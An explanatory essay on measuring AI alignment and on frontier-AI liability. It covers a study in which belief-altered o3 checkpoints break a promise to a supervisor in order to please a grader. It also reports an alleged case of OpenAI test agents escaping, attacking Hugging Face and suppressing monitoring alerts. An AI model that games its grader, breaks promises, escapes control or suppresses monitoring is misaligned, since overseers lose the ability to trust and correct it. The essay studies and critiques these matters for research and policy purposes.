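In *Getting AIs working toward human goals*, an article for The Conversation (2025), Kierans concedes that it is hard to learn the goals of agents such as ChatGPT because the language models behind them are black boxes. Interpretability research might reveal a model's inner "thoughts", or researchers might design AI that thinks transparently from the start. Until then, according to the article, it is "impossible to know whether an AI system is truly aligned". This is a serious limitation because the method takes an AI system's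 goals as an input. The problem did not arise in the shopping and driving examples because the researchers could assign the software a goal based on its commercial purpose or the penalties in the challenge.

In The Conversation, Kierans nevertheless hopes that developers will adopt practical tools to measure and improve alignment across diverse populations. The paper suggests that developers could train models to balance the preferences of several groups of annotators, the people who rate a model's answers. It also suggests that policymakers could require new frontier models to reach certain alignment scores on a chosen set of problem areas and preference data. Such a rule would have to fix the population, the problem areas and the source of every input in advance. Otherwise a developer could pass by adding trivial problem areas, as in the driving example.

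### Whose goals does a model serve?

Research on alignment often leaves out the information the score needs most. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reviews research on language technology and labels what papers try to align a model with, and the most common label is "underspecified".

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model sides with its users, its developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intentions, so anyone who inferred goals from behaviour alone would record no conflict for either model.

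To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the first style and subtracted the second copy's rate from the first copy's. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader.

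They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a similar test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

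Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they trained to please one known party. It identified the right party every time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, not to the method.

An auditor could use such a test to decide which goal to enter for an AI system when the people around it want different things, but the test does not supply a weight or a conflict value. The 87% is how often the model showed one behaviour in one artificial task, after researchers had altered its beliefs. The method also compares only the parties the researchers thought to include. The late version's behaviour depended so much on what it believed about the grader that neither "be honest" nor "finish the task" describes its goal well. "Do what the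 grader rewards" fits better, but the conflict value between that goal and the leadership's goal would change whenever the grader changed.

*A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of AI agents in which each agent must work out its role from limited evidence. An agent that fails to do so falls back on generic behaviour, and the team fails even though each member performs well alone. The researchers trained a small model to read a record of the team's work and find the mistake. Given the whole record at once, it named the responsible agent 61% of the time and the exact step 33% of the time, better than much larger general-purpose models. It was still often wrong about who caused a failure, which should be easier to establish than what an agent wants. Ye and colleagues explicitly limit their theory to observable coordination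 and make no claims about what language models represent internally. Neither they nor Højmark and colleagues cite the misalignment score.

Conflict values might instead come from records of people working with AI. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents. It distinguishes failures to carry out an explicit instruction from misunderstandings of what the developer meant. An auditor could turn the frequency of such failures into a rough conflict value for one pair of agents in one problem area. But the analysis counts a failure only when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back in the conversation, so the estimate would be too low wherever developers silently reject the agent's work or fix the code themselves.

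## The case for documenting AI risks to limit legal liability

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier, Sonsayar and Ghosh argue that many frontier AI developers reveal too little about their safety measures, tests and governance for anyone to verify their claims or assign liability when a system does harm. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The paper is mainly concerned with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk arising from such a model's capabilities, whatever its intended use. It proposes thorough safety documentation as the solution.

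The paper came out as a preprint in May 2025. Kierans presented it as a poster at the Technical AI Safety Conference that year and submitted it to AIES 2025, a conference on AI, ethics and society. It does not appear in the conference's *Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025), and in December 2025 a bibliographic database still listed it only as a preprint. Either AIES rejected the paper or the authors withdrew it.

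### The tugboat case

To win a negligence claim in an American court, an injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. They must also show that the defendant breached this duty and so caused the harm. A frontier AI developer might respond that it took the same precautions as its competitors. Kierans and colleagues use a 1932 case, *The T. J. Hooper*, to argue that this defense may not be enough.

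In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand found the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. What an industry usually does is evidence of reasonable care, but courts decide what reasonable care requires.

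Kierans and colleagues look to voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for an AI equivalent of the radio, a precaution that is available but not yet universal. One action NIST recommends for generative AI, GV-1.3-007, is to make a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. If a company had no such plan and its model caused a disaster, a plaintiff could use the guidance as evidence that a reasonable company would have had one.

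That evidence would not bind the court. A company breaks no law by ignoring voluntary guidance, and a jury might decide that it was careful in some other way. By contrast, breaking a safety statute can by itself establish a lack of reasonable care in many states. Kierans and colleagues blur this distinction when they move from NIST's guidance to a duty of care. NIST cannot create a legal duty by recommending something. The tugboat case supports the narrower claim that where a developer already owes a duty of care, the guidance can help a court decide what that duty requires.

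The plaintiff would also have to prove causation. This was fairly easy in the barge case, because the crews of other tugs had heard the warnings and taken shelter. A plan to halt development would have prevented harm only if someone had used it in time.

### Lessons from four industries

Nuclear power provides a model of governance and a precedent for limiting liability. Reactor operators need a licence and must keep safety records for a regulator. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Congress passed it because private insurers would not cover a catastrophe in full and companies were reluctant to build reactors without that cover.

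DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, sets 71 objectives for programs whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for those whose failure would be minor. Someone other than the program's author must check that some of these objectives are met. The comparison with AI works better for a developer's procedures than for the model itself, because aviation engineers trace code back to written requirements, and nobody can yet do this for the billions of weights in a neural network.

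Fault can be hard to trace in healthcare. When a patient gets worse after an operation, the cause may be the surgeon, a device, the hospital or the original illness. Harm from AI can similarly involve the company that trained the model, another that adapted it and a user who misused it. Records from each of them would show who knew of a danger and who could have acted, even if nobody can explain the model's output.

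Kierans and colleagues take the practice of disclosing flaws from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the software company privately and publishes the details once a fix is ready. But they warn that patching may not be enough for frontier AI. A programmer can often replace the faulty lines of an ordinary program, while retraining a model may hide a dangerous behaviour without removing it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and a patch cannot reverse a catastrophe. Developers therefore have to do and document the most important safety work before release.

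Under the resulting proposal, standards bodies would define adequate safety documentation, since an auditor or court needs something to compare a company's records with. Developers would document their safety measures, tests and governance, and regulators would enforce this. In 2025 Kierans also wrote a white paper on open standards for documenting and verifying AI safety, which won third place in a hackathon, and gave NIST feedback on its early work in the same area.

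### Who benefits from the records?

Kierans and colleagues present documentation as good for everyone. Injured people could find out what went wrong, the public could check a company's claims, and a careful developer could prove it had been careful. But the records protect a company only if they show it acted well.

Judge Hand later put the test for negligence into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

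B < P × L

Suppose a developer's engineers write that a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage and that a $50 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected loss is $100 million, so the precaution is worth taking. If the company skips it and the damage occurs, the plaintiff can use the company's own estimate to argue that it should have taken the precaution. Had the company never made the estimate, the plaintiff would have to reconstruct it. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise companies to write less documentation where it is voluntary.

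Companies that must document risks can still write vague records. American law partly addresses this problem in aviation and healthcare. It bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, and a 2005 law protects certain safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations. These rules encourage candour by withholding some evidence from injured people. A similar rule for AI could protect frank analyses of near misses while leaving test results open to the courts. It would still favour developers over plaintiffs on some points, so documentation would not benefit everyone equally.

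Concerns about trade secrets are easier to address, because a developer can show sensitive details to a regulator or auditor in confidence. Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers than for small firms, since training a frontier model is already very expensive.

Other critics doubt that negligence is the right basis for liability. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends it with qualifications, and expects tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to govern most frontier AI development while regulation remains weak. But according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), many tort scholars have concluded that negligence will ordinarily be infeasible to prove because AI decisions are opaque.

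The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability instead. A developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm from its frontier models however careful it had been, as companies that use explosives often must. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see" because the companies hold the evidence. Good documentation would answer much of this objection by showing what the company tested and decided. It would not explain why the model acted as it did, and even under strict liability, victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

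### Would a cap make developers less careful?

The liability cap is the most questionable part of the proposal. In the example above, the $50 million precaution saves the company $100 million in expected damages. With liability capped at $1 billion, it saves only $10 million, so a company that cares only about its own costs will not buy it.

Bankruptcy has a similar effect even without a cap, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives this as one reason frontier companies underinvest in safety. It proposes making these companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company cannot pay, on the model of the state associations that cover failed insurers' debts. Each company would then have a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

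The Price-Anderson Act already contains a version of this. Each large reactor has about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. In the most serious accidents, operators also waive many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The Act therefore limits what the nuclear industry might owe while making compensation easier and more certain for the public. A cap for AI developers without the shared fund and the waiver would protect the companies without giving the public those benefits.

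Policymakers could instead make the cap a reward for honest documentation. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares ordinary liability with immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and with no-fault compensation. The cap could apply only to developers with independently checked records, and lapse if they had concealed a known danger. This would give developers a reason to document honestly, but the cap would still weaken their incentive to prevent damage above the limit.

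### The law in late 2026

When the preprint appeared, no American state had a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks. Three states have since passed one, although there is no evidence that the paper influenced them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the American laws, and the AI Act itself sets out the EU's duties.

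| Law | Applies from | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep technical documentation |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
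| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws turn some of what the paper called good practice into legal duties. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a framework, but each company writes its own, so the law does more to disclose safety standards than to set them. Illinois's audits are the state measure closest to the outside validation that Kierans and colleagues borrow from aviation.

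The laws do less for injured people. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the fine does not compensate them. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. This would have linked documentation to compensation much as the paper recommends, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

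### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending case may show how a court treats inadequate safeguards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, where Ghosh worked when the liability paper appeared. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

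The suit illustrates both sides of the argument about records. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If this is true, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out most of the incidents. But the complaint also cites what OpenAI did publish, including a report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and later research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer, although the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices.

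An OpenAI spokesperson said in the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This argument resembles the tug owners' appeal to the custom of their trade. It might show that the problem is hard, but not that better isolation or monitoring was unavailable. OpenAI says it has since strengthened both.

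California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case will not directly test the paper's theory of negligence. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders could matter far more than a penalty of that amount.

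Florida's suit against OpenAI includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. It could test the duty of care more directly, but it is about ChatGPT's alleged role in a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting, not the loss of control over AI agents.
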